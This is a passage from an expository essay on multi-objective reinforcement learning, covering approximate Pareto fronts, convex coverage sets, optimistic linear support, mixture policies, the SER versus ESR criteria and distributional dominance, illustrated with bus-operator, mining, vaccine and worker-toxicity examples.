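Many policies on a large front differ by amounts nobody would notice. An ε-approximate front is a set of policies that contains, for every available policy π, some π′ with

(1 + ε) Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every objective i.

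This only makes sense if the values are positive. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that a small set of this kind exists under very general conditions. Their proof divides the space of values into cells by cutting the range of each objective into intervals whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end. Two policies in the same cell are within a factor of 1 + ε of each other on every objective, so it is enough to keep one policy from each occupied cell. If values lie between 1 and K, each objective has about log K / log(1 + ε) intervals. The number of cells is therefore polynomial in 1/ε and in the size of the problem, but exponential in the number of objectives. Chatterjee and colleagues extend the result to discounted MDPs and show that such a set can be computed in polynomial time if the number of objectives is fixed and policies may be randomized.

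For the chain with over a million undominated values, Perny and colleagues calculate that 146 are enough for a tolerance of 10%. In fact, ten are enough if we space them evenly from one eleventh to ten elevenths of the total. The grid guarantees a small set but not the smallest. For two objectives, Perny and colleagues also give a greedy method that finds the smallest set. In a similar chain with 31 states, this method kept 8 policies, while the grid kept 194.

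Even with approximation, the number of points needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) shows that when scores lie between 0 and 1 and the slack is a fixed amount t instead of a factor, (1 + 1/t)ⁿ⁻¹ points are enough to cover any front with n objectives. For a slack of 0.1, this is 11 points with two objectives, 14,641 with five and over two billion with ten. Those are worst-case figures, but *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (Compton, Lugosi and colleagues, 2026) shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Suppose the objectives come in pairs, and each pair shares one unit in any proportion. No split gives both members of a pair at least 1/1.9 of a unit. A set that covers everything within a factor of 1.9 therefore needs a different point for each way of choosing one objective from every pair to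 receive the whole unit, which means at least 1,024 points for 20 objectives.

A very coarse approximation is easy to find if policies may use chance. Compton and colleagues start from the observation that, if no value is negative, taking the best policy for each of n objectives and picking one of them at random with equal probability gives an expected value of at least 1/n of the maximum on every objective. If the bus operator tosses a coin between A and C, its expected values are (6, 6), which is at least half the maximum on each objective.

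A small loss on each objective need not mean a small loss of utility, which seems to me the main weakness of this remedy.

If the utility function is a weighted sum with non-negative weights, an ε-approximate front always contains a policy with at least 1/(1 + ε) of the best utility. There is no such guarantee for other utility functions. For example, at a tolerance of 15%, the operator can drop D and keep B in its place, because 7 × 1.15 is just over 8. But the operator with the licence would lose that licence under B.

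One way around this is to allow no slack on the objective with the threshold. *Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) studies approximations that are exact on some objectives. The grid argument shows why small sets exist that are exact on one. If we build the grid from every objective except clean air and keep the policy with the cleanest air in each cell, we lose no clean air by dropping the others. With exact clean air and 15% slack on punctuality, the operator has to keep D.

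Assuming more about the user can also shrink the front. Perny and colleagues consider users who prefer a more even split of the same total, which may be reasonable when the objectives are the payoffs of different people. Under this assumption, only the two most even splits remain in the chain with over a million undominated values, but other chains still keep exponentially many values.

### Never beaten, but never the best

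If a policy is on the front, then for each rival with a different value, some increasing utility function ranks the policy above that rival, but the function can differ from rival to rival. The policy is worth keeping only if it does at least as well as all its rivals under a single admissible function. The bonus construction always gives such a function when every increasing function is admissible, but a smaller set of utility functions may not contain one.

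Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. Suppose the first yields 10 units of one mineral, the second yields 10 units of another, and the third yields 4 units of each. No site dominates another. If the company sells everything at market prices, scaled so that the two prices add up to 1, the third site earns 4 whatever the prices are. One of the prices must be at least 0.5, so the better of the other two sites earns at least 5. The company can therefore rule out the third site before it knows the prices, just as the bus operator could rule out D if it were sure that its utility was a weighted sum.

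## What changes if utility is a weighted sum?

The mining company could drop its third site because it sold everything at market prices, so its utility was a weighted sum with unknown weights. The bus operator is in the same position if it knows that

u(**V**) = w × punctuality + (1 − w) × clean air

for some w between 0 and 1, but doesn't know w. The utility of each policy is then a straight line in w:

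| Policy | Value | Utility | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | 2 + 8w | 0.625 to 1 |
| B | (7, 7) | 7 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| C | (2, 10) | 10 − 8w | 0 to 0.375 |
| D | (4, 8) | 8 − 4w | never |
| E | (6, 5) | 5 + w | never |

D comes closest to being best at w = 0.375, where it scores 6.5 and both B and C score 7. So the operator can now rule out D as well as E. If the operator knows a range for w, it may be able to rule out more policies.

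### The convex hull and the convex coverage set

Roijers and colleagues use the term convex hull for the undominated set when utility is a weighted sum. It contains each policy π that, for some weights **w**, satisfies **w**·**V**(π) ≥ **w**·**V**(π′) for every available policy π′. A convex coverage set is a subset of the convex hull that contains a best policy for every **w**. If the operator has to pick one of the five policies outright, both sets consist of A, B and C.

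In geometry, the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. The multi-objective convex hull includes only policies whose values lie on the part of that region's boundary that faces towards higher values. It excludes D because D's value lies below the line from B to C.

Many authors use "convex hull" and "convex coverage set" interchangeably, which does little harm when policies are deterministic. When policies can be random, the convex hull can be infinite. For example, at w = 0.375, B and C both score 7, and so does every random choice between them. The convex coverage set still needs only three policies. A convex coverage set never needs policies that use randomness or memory, because fixing the weights gives an ordinary MDP.

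The convex coverage set can be far smaller than the Pareto front. In the chain with over a million undominated values, the two totals always add up to the same number. A user therefore wants the highest possible first total if w is above 0.5 and the highest possible second total if w is below 0.5, so two policies are enough.

The assumption also saves work during the computation. *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Whiteson and Roijers, 2016) gives an example with one state, two actions with rewards (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a discount factor of 0.5. The planner lists the values attainable in one step, then in two, and so on. If it discards only dominated vectors, the list contains two vectors after one step, four after two and eight after three. If it keeps only the vectors needed to reach the highest weighted sum for every choice of weights, the list never grows beyond two, and after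 three steps it contains (3.5, 0) and (0, 3.5). This second method is called convex hull value iteration. Its checks take more computation, because each one requires solving a linear program, whereas checking dominance only requires comparing numbers.

### Finding every needed policy with finitely many solves

The convex coverage set can also be built by solving the single-objective problem for one choice of weights after another. There are infinitely many weights to choose from, and a fixed grid can miss a policy that is best only in a narrow interval. Optimistic linear support avoids this by choosing each new weight based on the policies it has already found.

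It relies on the shape of the best attainable utility as a function of the weights, which Roijers and colleagues call the upper surface. For the bus operator, this is the highest of the five lines at each w. It falls from 10 at w = 0 to 7 at w = 0.375, stays flat until 0.625, and rises back to 10 at w = 1. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex and made of straight pieces.

The method finds the operator's set in five solves:

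1. It solves the problem for w = 0 and w = 1, which gives C and A.
2. The lines for C and A cross at w = 0.5, where both score 6. A convex curve cannot rise above the straight line between two of its points. The best utility is 10 at both ends, so it is at most 10 at w = 0.5, and an unknown policy could improve on C and A by at most 4 there.
3. It solves for w = 0.5 and finds B, which scores 7. The line for B crosses the other two at w = 0.375 and w = 0.625. The same reasoning limits the best utility at each of these corners to 7.75, a possible improvement of 0.75. A policy with value (4, 10), for instance, would reach this limit at 0.375.
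4. It solves for w = 0.375 and w = 0.625. No policy scores more than 7 at either, so the set is complete.

Checking the corners is enough because the surface formed by the known policies is straight between corners. The true surface is convex, so the gap between the two surfaces is also convex. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so if there is no gap at the corners, there is no gap anywhere.

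With more than two objectives, each policy in the set is best for a region of weights instead of an interval. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) proves that these regions are convex and closed, and that solving only at their extreme points is enough to find every policy needed. The method eventually stops because a finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. With two objectives, finding a set of k policies takes 2k − 1 solves, ignoring ties.

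The method is called "optimistic" because it always solves next at the corner with the largest possible improvement. It can stop once that improvement is small enough, so an operator willing to lose up to 0.75 could stop after three solves. Whiteson and Roijers note that if each solve is only approximate, the resulting set has the same error bound as the solver. They report that the method is faster than convex hull value iteration for small and medium numbers of objectives, and slower for large numbers.

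The method adapts a 1988 algorithm designed for problems where the agent cannot observe the full state. Roijers and colleagues explain the connection by imagining that only one of the objectives counts and the agent doesn't know which. The weights then serve as the agent's probabilities that each objective is the one that counts.

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) applies the method to an agent that must handle new tasks without further training. If the reward for every task is a weighted sum of the same features, the features can be treated as objectives, and a convex coverage set contains a best policy for every task. The method then uses the corners to choose the next training task.

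### What the assumption costs

If a planner assumes a weighted sum and hands over only A, B and C, the operator with the licence cannot choose D. It has to settle for C and gets a punctuality of 2 instead of 4.

The mining company's third site may be a similar case. Roijers and colleagues suggest that the owner might prefer this site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. An owner with this preference has a utility function that is not a weighted sum, even if nobody has written it down.

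An operator who adjusts weights by hand until they like the result can run into the same problem. As they raise w from 0, the solver returns C until w reaches 0.375, then switches to B. The operator never sees a policy between (2, 10) and (7, 7), and may wrongly conclude that none exists.

The weights also depend on the units. Li and colleagues warn that an objective with a much larger scale can dominate the sum even if its weight is small. Suppose the operator multiplies all punctuality scores by 60, as a change from hours to minutes would. A is then best whenever w is above about 0.027. An operator who sets w = 0.1, thinking this makes punctuality a minor concern, will get A, the policy with the dirtiest air.

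### Mixing policies

If the operator may use chance, it has a better option than D. A mixture policy draws one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout. If it picks B with probability p and C otherwise, its value is

p(7, 7) + (1 − p)(2, 10) = (2 + 5p, 10 − 3p).

An even mix has value (4.5, 8.5), which dominates D. If the clean air requirement applies to the average, the operator can do better still by choosing B two thirds of the time. This gives clean air of exactly 8 and punctuality of about 5.3.

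This works for every policy that the convex coverage set leaves out, as long as chance is acceptable and only averages matter. Mixtures of the set's members then yield the whole Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues credit this result to a 2009 paper by Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some policy π has a value that no mixture of the set's members equals or dominates.
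2. The vectors that some mixture equals or dominates form a convex region. Since **V**(π) lies outside it, a flat surface separates the two.
3. The region contains everything below any of its points, so the direction perpendicular to that surface has no negative entries. We can use it as a vector of weights.
4. Under these weights, π scores higher than every member of the set. But a convex coverage set contains a best policy for all weights, so π cannot exist.

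With n objectives, mixing at most n policies is enough to reach any point on the front, but not every mixture is on the front. For example, an even mix of A and C has value (6, 6), which is worse than B on both objectives. With two objectives, only mixtures of neighbours stay on the front, here A with B or B with C. With three or more, it is harder to tell which policies to mix. Li and colleagues point out that optimistic linear support finds the corners of the front but doesn't give a way to construct the faces between them. Their own algorithm finds both.

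The agent can also randomise in each state instead of making its random choice at the start. Roijers and colleagues report that Wakuta proved a similar result for such policies in 1999. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the values of all memoryless policies of this kind form a convex set. They conclude that every policy on the Pareto front is best for some weighted sum, so weighted sums are not the bottleneck in finding the front.

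This is correct, but "best" includes ties. At w = 0.375, B, C and all their mixtures score 7, so a solver may return any of them. At w = 0.625, A and B tie, so it may return either one or a mixture of the two. At every other weight, it returns A, B or C. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that almost all weights lead to a corner of the front, that most algorithms favour deterministic policies anyway, and that a tiny error in the weights is enough to break a tie.

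Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward. Suppose the operator chooses once between B and C, and receives a bonus of α times the entropy of the choice, which is highest when the two are equally likely. The best probability of choosing B is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(8w − 3)/α)).

This rises smoothly with w instead of jumping from 0 to 1. For α = 1, the operator gets its two-thirds mix at w ≈ 0.46. A larger α makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the weights but distorts the original problem more.

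Lu and colleagues tested an algorithm based on this idea on four simulated robots. It earned higher average returns than two earlier methods and a version of one of them that Lu and colleagues had adapted to continuous actions. However, they measured performance by randomly weighted sums. The experiments support the claim that the bonus makes training more stable, but they don't test whether a user with some other utility function would get a suitable policy.

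The upper surface can also be useful when utility is not a weighted sum, for example when a user judges a policy by its worst objective. If the user can choose among policies at random, the best result they can get equals the lowest height of the surface. For the bus operator that height is 7, which B achieves. Without B, the lowest height would be 6, at w = 0.5, and an even mix of A and C would achieve it. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this fact in a learning method that searches for the weights at which the surface is lowest. The search is manageable because the surface is convex.

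### When chance is unacceptable

Roijers and colleagues draw a consequence that they describe as surprising. The Pareto front is the most common definition of a solution in this field, but computing it is necessary only when utility may be nonlinear and policies must also be deterministic. If either condition fails, a convex coverage set is enough. (Like the mixing argument, this assumes that utility applies to averages.)

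So it matters a lot whether users accept chance. Medical treatment is the standard example of a case where they may not. Roijers and colleagues say that flipping a coin to choose a treatment may be inappropriate or even unethical. One reason is that the patient never experiences the average. If treatment B is mild and unreliable and treatment C is harsh and effective, a coin toss never gives the patient the moderate treatment that the average describes. This is an objection to applying utility to averages, and mixing can fail when utility applies to each run.

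Another objection to choosing treatments by coin toss would remain even if a hospital cared only about its averages. Two patients with the same condition and wishes could receive different treatments, and the doctor's only explanation would be the coin toss. A doctor who won't randomize for this reason needs to know about D, because the mixture that dominates it is not available.

The bus operator can get the same long-run averages as the mixture without randomizing, by running B on two days out of three and C on the third. Someone has to keep count, and the method requires many runs, so it doesn't help a patient who will be treated once.

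### When is a weighted sum justified?

The clearest case is still the open market, where prices supply the weights. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) uses it as an example too.

Even here, utility is a weighted sum only if the seller is too small to affect the prices and an extra unit of money is worth the same however much the seller already has. A mine that sells enough silver to lower its price violates the first condition, and one that goes bankrupt below a certain income violates the second.

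Without prices, one has to examine the user's preferences. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* gives a suitable condition, additive independence, which applies to utility over the results of individual runs. Objectives are additive independent if the user's ranking of gambles depends only on the probabilities of each objective's results, not on which results occur together.

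For the bus operator, we can compare two gambles:

- an even chance of (10, 10) or (2, 2);
- an even chance of (10, 2) or (2, 10).

In both gambles, each objective is equally likely to be 10 or 2. Additive independence requires the operator to be indifferent between the gambles, whatever numbers replace 10 and 2. An operator that earns nothing without its licence violates this condition because it prefers the first gamble, the only one in which high punctuality can coincide with clean enough air. Someone who mainly fears everything going wrong at once would prefer the second.

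It is easy to see why the condition makes utility additive. Let (x₀, y₀) be the worst result and set its utility to 0. The user is indifferent between an even gamble on (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) and an even gamble on (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). The expected utilities must therefore be equal, so

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).

The first term depends only on x and the second only on y.

Additivity is a weaker condition than a weighted sum, because each term may be a curve. For example, a user's utility could be the square root of punctuality plus the square root of clean air. This additive utility gives D a score of 4.83 and A and C 4.58 each. No weighted sum ranks D above both, because D beats A only if w is below 0.5 and beats C only if w is above 0.5. For a weighted sum, the user must also be indifferent, on each objective, between a gamble and getting its average for certain.

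If utility applies to averages, a weighted sum requires a constant rate of exchange between objectives. One point of punctuality must be worth the same amount of clean air at (10, 2), where the air is bad, as at (2, 10), where it is good. Many users would probably say it isn't. A weighted sum may still be a reasonable approximation when the policies differ only slightly, since a smooth utility function is nearly linear over short distances. It is riskier when the policies are far apart or when the utility function has a threshold between them.

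### How common the assumption still is

Recent methods still use weighted sums. Rodriguez-Soto lists linearity among the mild structural assumptions that researchers typically make about an otherwise unspecified utility function. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a paper on self-managing communication networks, restricts preferences to weighted sums, so it uses the convex coverage set.

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a weighted sum and describe this as common in the field. Their method trains the agent on a wider range of rewards than the weighted sums of the objectives. When a user later specifies weights, the method computes a vector from the weighted rewards and uses it to select a policy, without further training. In their experiments, it clearly outperformed earlier methods on a standard set of multi-objective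 tasks.

To support the assumption, they cite Lu and colleagues' result that weighted sums can reach any point on the Pareto front. The result seems to give weaker support than a reader might think. In the basic form of their own method, the agent takes the highest-scoring action in each state, so its policies are deterministic, and Lu and colleagues identify determinism as one reason such methods miss most of the front. Missing those points does no harm if the user's utility is a weighted sum. But a user with a threshold would have to mix several of the resulting policies, and would need to know that this is possible.

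Other recent work does not assume that utility is a weighted sum. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a weighted Tchebycheff function, to systematically explore the policies that no small adjustment can improve on every objective at once, with a guarantee on how much experience the agent needs. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses welfare functions, which favour an even spread across the objectives. Its method learns a set of fair policies for users with different preferences, whereas earlier methods of this kind learned one fair policy for fixed preferences.

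## Should utility be applied to the average result or to each outcome?

Unless utility is a weighted sum, the user must also say whether it applies to average results or to each run. If **G** is the return of a single run, the two standard ways to score a policy are:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the returns first and then applies the utility function: u(E[**G**]).
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to each run's return and then averages: E[u(**G**)].

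For a weighted sum, the two scores are equal because **w** · E[**G**] = E[**w** · **G**]. They are also equal, whatever the utility function, if every run of the policy gives the same return. They can differ when the returns vary and u is curved. A policy's ESR score is never higher than its SER score if u is concave, so that further gains are worth less and less, and never lower if u is convex.

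Vamplew and colleagues recommend ESR when the user cares about the outcome of each run, and SER when the user cares about the average over many runs. Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, describes a commuter who wants to get to work quickly and cheaply, and can either drive or take public transport, which is slower but cheaper. Someone who makes this trip every day will probably judge it by the average time and cost over some months, which suggests SER. ESR is the natural choice for a patient who takes a treatment once.

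The same activity can call for either criterion. In another of Hayes's examples, a power station must limit its CO₂ emissions. If the legal limit is annual, clean days make up for dirty ones and SER is appropriate. If the limit is daily, they don't, and the operator should use ESR.

This example treats one day as one run. If the designer modelled the whole year as a single run, the annual limit would apply to each run, and ESR would suit that law too. So the choice of criterion depends partly on what the designer counts as a run. It also depends on the user. For example, a commuter who will lose their job the next time they are an hour late cares about each day.

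### Three actions and one utility function

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the two criteria and a weighted sum each lead to a different choice. The agent's first step earns nothing and takes it to a state with three actions. The utility function is u(x, y) = log x + log y = log(xy), so a result has higher utility when the product of its two entries is larger.

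| Choice | Return | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |
| a₂ | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| a₃ | (1, 9) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Even mix of a₁ and a₃ | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | log 25 | log 9 |

Under SER, the even mix is best. Its average return is (5, 5), whose product is 25. No other choice can match it because the two entries of an average return never add up to more than 10, and two numbers with a sum of at most 10 have a product of at most 25.

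Under ESR, the balanced action a₂ is best. The mix scores only log 9 because every run ends in a lopsided result. More generally, the ESR score of a mixture policy is the average of its members' scores, so a mixture can never score higher than its best member.

A weighted sum never selects a₂. With weight w on the first objective, a₁ scores 1 + 8w and a₃ scores 9 − 8w. The better of these is always at least 5, while a₂ always scores 4. A convex coverage set therefore contains only a₁ and a₃. An SER user who is willing to randomize needs only these two, because they can mix them. But an ESR user who receives only this set cannot do better than log 9, with or without mixing.

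ESR does not always favour the safer option. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries under the convex utility function u(x, y) = x² + y². The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.02, but the second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because squaring magnifies its rare large result.

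ESR also requires us to know more about the utility function than SER does. Both require knowing which certain results the user prefers to which others, but ESR also requires knowing how the user feels about gambles. For example, xy and log(xy) are interchangeable under SER because they put all average results in the same order, but they can lead to different choices under ESR. If the options are (4, 4) for certain and an even chance of (1, 1) or (6, 6), a user with utility xy prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 18.5 rather than 16. A user with utility log(xy) prefers the certain result, which has an expected utility of log 16 rather than log 6.

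### Does SER violate the independence axiom?

The independence axiom implies that replacing one prize in a gamble with an equally good prize leaves the gamble equally good. SER can violate this because it can value a mixture of two equally good options more than either option alone. For example, under SER, a coin toss that leads to a₃ on both heads and tails is worth log 9. If the prize for heads is replaced with a₁, which is also worth log 9, the toss should still be worth log 9, but under SER it is worth log 25.

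The bus operator with a licence to protect also violated independence, and one could blame the sharp threshold there, but the logarithmic utility function has no threshold. SER satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms only if it ranks policies as some weighted sum would. If an SER user's choices satisfy the axioms, they also maximize the expected value of some function v. SER scores any gamble **G** the same as receiving its average result for certain, because the two have the same average. So E[v(**G**)] = v(E[**G**]) for every gamble, and this holds only if v is a weighted sum plus a constant.

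For a choice that the user makes only once, the violation looks like a mistake. Suppose the coin comes up heads and selects a₁. That result is worth log 9 to the user, but another toss is worth log 25, so they would want to toss again. The same would happen after every toss, and they would never be content to act on the result.

The usual reply is that SER is meant for users who run the policy many times and care about the long-run average. Suppose the user tosses the coin afresh before each of N runs, and applies u to the average return of those N runs. This user maximizes an ordinary expected utility, with the whole series as the outcome, and so satisfies independence. Their expected utility is:

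| Number of runs | Fresh coin toss each time | a₂ each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 9 | log 16 |
| 2 | log 15 | log 16 |
| 3 | log 18.3 | log 16 |
| 10 | log 23.3 | log 16 |
| 100 | log 24.8 | log 16 |

With one run, this score equals the ESR score, and it approaches the SER score of log 25 as the number of runs grows. After 100 runs, the average on each objective has an expected value of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the user can treat it as nearly certain. Mixing is already the better choice with three runs.

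I think this reply succeeds, but only where the average return converges to its expected value. Mertens and colleagues state explicitly that there must be enough time for the expected returns to materialise. Their example is a company whose servers process large numbers of videos every day, so it cares about average power use, throughput and delay. Time alone is not enough if the same chance event affects every run, such as a single coin toss that determines the whole year's results, a cold winter or a rise in fuel prices. SER then overstates the expected utility of a user with a concave utility function.

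### Dominance when the utility function is unknown

If we know only that more of each objective is better and we apply utility to the average result (SER), we can discard every policy whose average is dominated by another policy's. If we apply utility to each outcome (ESR), discarding those policies can remove the one the user wants.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who must choose one of five vaccines. Each outcome has a rating from 0 to 5 for safety and another for effectiveness, with 5 the best. Two of the vaccines are:

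| | Possible outcomes (safety, effectiveness) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | (4, 2) 80%, (3, 2) 10%, (2, 1) 5%, (2, 0) 5% | (3.7, 1.85) |
| Vaccine 3 | (5, 4) 60%, (3, 4) 20%, (1, 3) 10%, (1, 0) 10% | (3.8, 3.5) |

Vaccine 3 is better on both averages, but it has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, while vaccine 1's rating is never below 2. A traveller who mainly fears severe side effects could reasonably choose vaccine 1. To avoid ruling out such options, we have to compare whole distributions of returns.

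With one objective, economists have a standard way to do this, first-order stochastic dominance. Let F(z) be the probability that the return is at most z. A return X dominates a return Y if F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z, so that X is never more likely to fall at or below any given level. For a smooth utility function, integration by parts gives

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(z) [F_Y(z) − F_X(z)] dz,

which cannot be negative if u is increasing. So every user who wants more finds X at least as good.

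Hayes and colleagues extend this to several objectives by letting F(**v**) be the probability that the return is at most vᵢ on every objective i. One policy "ESR dominates" another if its F is nowhere higher and somewhere lower. The ESR set contains the policies that no other policy ESR dominates. According to their definitions, every user with an increasing utility function prefers the dominating policy.

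That is not true in general. Compare two policies:

- X gives (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability.
- Y gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability.

X never gives a return that is below 1 on both objectives, and Y does so half the time. So F_X is lower than F_Y when both entries of **v** are at least 0 and below 1. Everywhere else the two functions are equal, so X dominates Y. But consider a user who values a result by its smaller entry. X always gives this user 0, and Y gives them 0.5 on average. (This utility function stays level when only the larger entry rises. Adding a tenth of the sum of the entries makes it strictly increasing, and the user still prefers Y, by 0.6 to 0.1.)

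Hayes and colleagues first define dominance by comparing the distributions of utility under every increasing utility function, which is sound. The problem arises when they replace this with the comparison of F to make it computable. With one objective, a return that is not low is high, but with two, a return can avoid being low on both and still be low on one. They say that a version based on the probability that the return dominates a given vector can be used instead, but for X and Y that version finds no dominance in either direction.

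#### What the theorems assume

The theorem that Hayes and colleagues prove has an extra condition, which their definitions leave out. For two objectives, it requires

∂²u / ∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0,

which means that improving one objective is worth no more when the other is high than when it is low. To see why this matters, suppose that returns lie between 0 and m₁ on the first objective and between 0 and m₂ on the second. Let Δ = F_Y − F_X, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the same differences for each objective taken alone. Integrating by parts twice gives

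E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u₁(s, m₂) Δ₁(s) ds + ∫ u₂(m₁, t) Δ₂(t) dt − ∬ u₁₂(s, t) Δ(s, t) ds dt,

where the subscripts on u stand for partial derivatives. If X dominates Y, none of the Δs is negative, so the first two terms cannot be negative for any increasing u. The last term cannot be negative either if u₁₂ ≤ 0. If u₁₂ is positive, the last term counts against X and may outweigh the other two.

The condition covers only users who would rather have one good result and one bad one than gamble on getting either two good results or two bad ones. That excludes many ordinary users. For example, the operator that earns nothing without its licence prefers the gamble.

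Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) state the condition explicitly in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* and call users who satisfy it multivariate risk-averse. Their test, distributional dominance, compares F and also requires the dominating policy to have a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone. The distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy dominates by this test.

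The additional requirement ensures that the distributional undominated set contains the whole Pareto front of average results, which the ESR set may not. For example, if X and Y are the only policies, both are on the Pareto front because both have the average (0.5, 0.5), but the ESR set excludes Y. The distributional undominated set keeps Y because X and Y have the same distribution on each objective taken alone.

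But a small change brings the problem back. If X gives (0, 1.1) instead of (0, 1), it has a strictly better distribution on the second objective and now also dominates Y by the stricter test. The user who looks at the smaller entry still gets 0 from X and 0.5 from Y, so the set no longer contains this user's best policy.

Röpke and colleagues motivate their work with a user of this kind, a patient who wants a balance between a treatment's effectiveness and comfort and whose utility is the product of the two. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A has the better averages, but the patient's utility is 0 from A and 0.2025 from B. The set keeps B in this case. But the cross-derivative of a product is 1, so the patient's utility function does not satisfy the condition, and the theorem does not guarantee that the set will contain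 the patient's best treatment in other cases.

#### A test that works for every increasing utility function

Cai, Zhang and colleagues use a stronger order in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. One distribution dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that never falls when an objective rises. They prove that any policy that is best for some strictly increasing utility function is undominated, so discarding dominated policies never removes the best option for a user with such a function. The undominated policies again include the whole Pareto front.

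We can restate this order without mentioning utility. Call a set of vectors an upper set if, whenever it contains a vector, it also contains every vector that is at least as high on all objectives. Then X dominates Y exactly when their distributions differ and

P(X ∈ U) ≥ P(Y ∈ U) for every upper set U.

The condition is necessary because some user might care only whether the result lies in U. It is also sufficient because, for a utility function with values between 0 and 1, expected utility is the integral of P(u(X) > c) over c from 0 to 1, and the results with utility above c always form an upper set.

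Under this test, neither of the original X and Y dominates the other, because each is more likely than the other to fall in a different upper set. X always falls in the set of results with at least one entry of 1 or more, while Y does so half the time. Y falls in the set of results with both entries at 1 or more half the time, and X never does.

There can be many upper sets, but an easier check works when there are finitely many outcomes. X is at least as good as Y for everyone if we can match all of Y's probability with equal amounts of X's so that, in each match, X's outcome is at least as high on every objective. For example, vaccine 4 gives (2, 1) or (3, 1) with probability 0.4 each, and (3, 2) or (1, 0) with probability 0.1 each. We can match the first two outcomes with vaccine 1's 80% chance of (4, 2), the third with its chance of (3, 2), and the last with its chances of (2, 1) and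 (2, 0). So nobody who wants more of both objectives has a reason to choose vaccine 4 over vaccine 1.

The flaw in the comparison of F causes no error in this example. The ESR set consists of vaccines 1 and 3, and matching outcomes shows that vaccine 1 also dominates vaccines 2 and 5 in the stronger sense. The flaw also causes no error in the other test problem that Hayes and colleagues use, a choice among five options with two possible outcomes each. But the stronger order can never discard more policies than the comparison of F, and in other problems it may leave the user with a longer list.

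Comparing a policy with mixtures of the others can shorten the list. If a mixture has higher expected utility than a policy, so does at least one member of the mixture, because the mixture's expected utility is the average of its members'. Röpke and colleagues use this argument to define a smaller set, the convex distributional undominated set, for multivariate risk-averse users. Unlike the similar argument under SER, this one does not require anyone to run the mixture, so it also works for a patient who refuses to have their treatment chosen at random.

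### When several timescales matter at once

A third criterion, which suits separate harms such as the car's collisions, applies the utility function to the reward at every step and adds up the results:

E[u(**r**₀) + γu(**r**₁) + γ²u(**r**₂) + …].

In August 2026 Mertens and colleagues argued that a single problem may need all three criteria. Their main example is exposure to toxic substances. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, smaller doses can do harm over a month, and very small ones over years. A company may care about its average waiting time because of costs, and about individual customers' waits because of bad reviews. Radiotherapy has to limit the dose in each session while delivering a large enough total to kill the tumour.

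They tested this on an invented company with three workers and three daily tasks. Each day the company assigns one worker to each task. A worker's dose is the toxicity of the task times (1 − skill), plus some random noise, and never below zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
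| Worker 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

A run lasts 30 days, and each worker's dose is a separate objective. The daily utility function gives each worker a score that falls from about 1 to about 0 as the dose passes 25. The monthly utility function does the same around a total dose of 400, and serves for both ESR and SER. Each criterion had its own learning algorithm. A fourth algorithm maximized the product of the three utilities. Mertens and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, and the policies they report are:

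- Per-step utility: keep workers on the tasks that match their skill. (A later passage describes this policy as one that switches workers, which does not fit the daily utility function.)
- ESR: rotate the workers so that all three get a monthly dose of around 400, even if some exceed the daily limit at times.
- SER: rotate workers 1 and 2 to keep them under 400, and sacrifice worker 3.
- All three combined: give worker 3 the most toxic task even more often than under SER.

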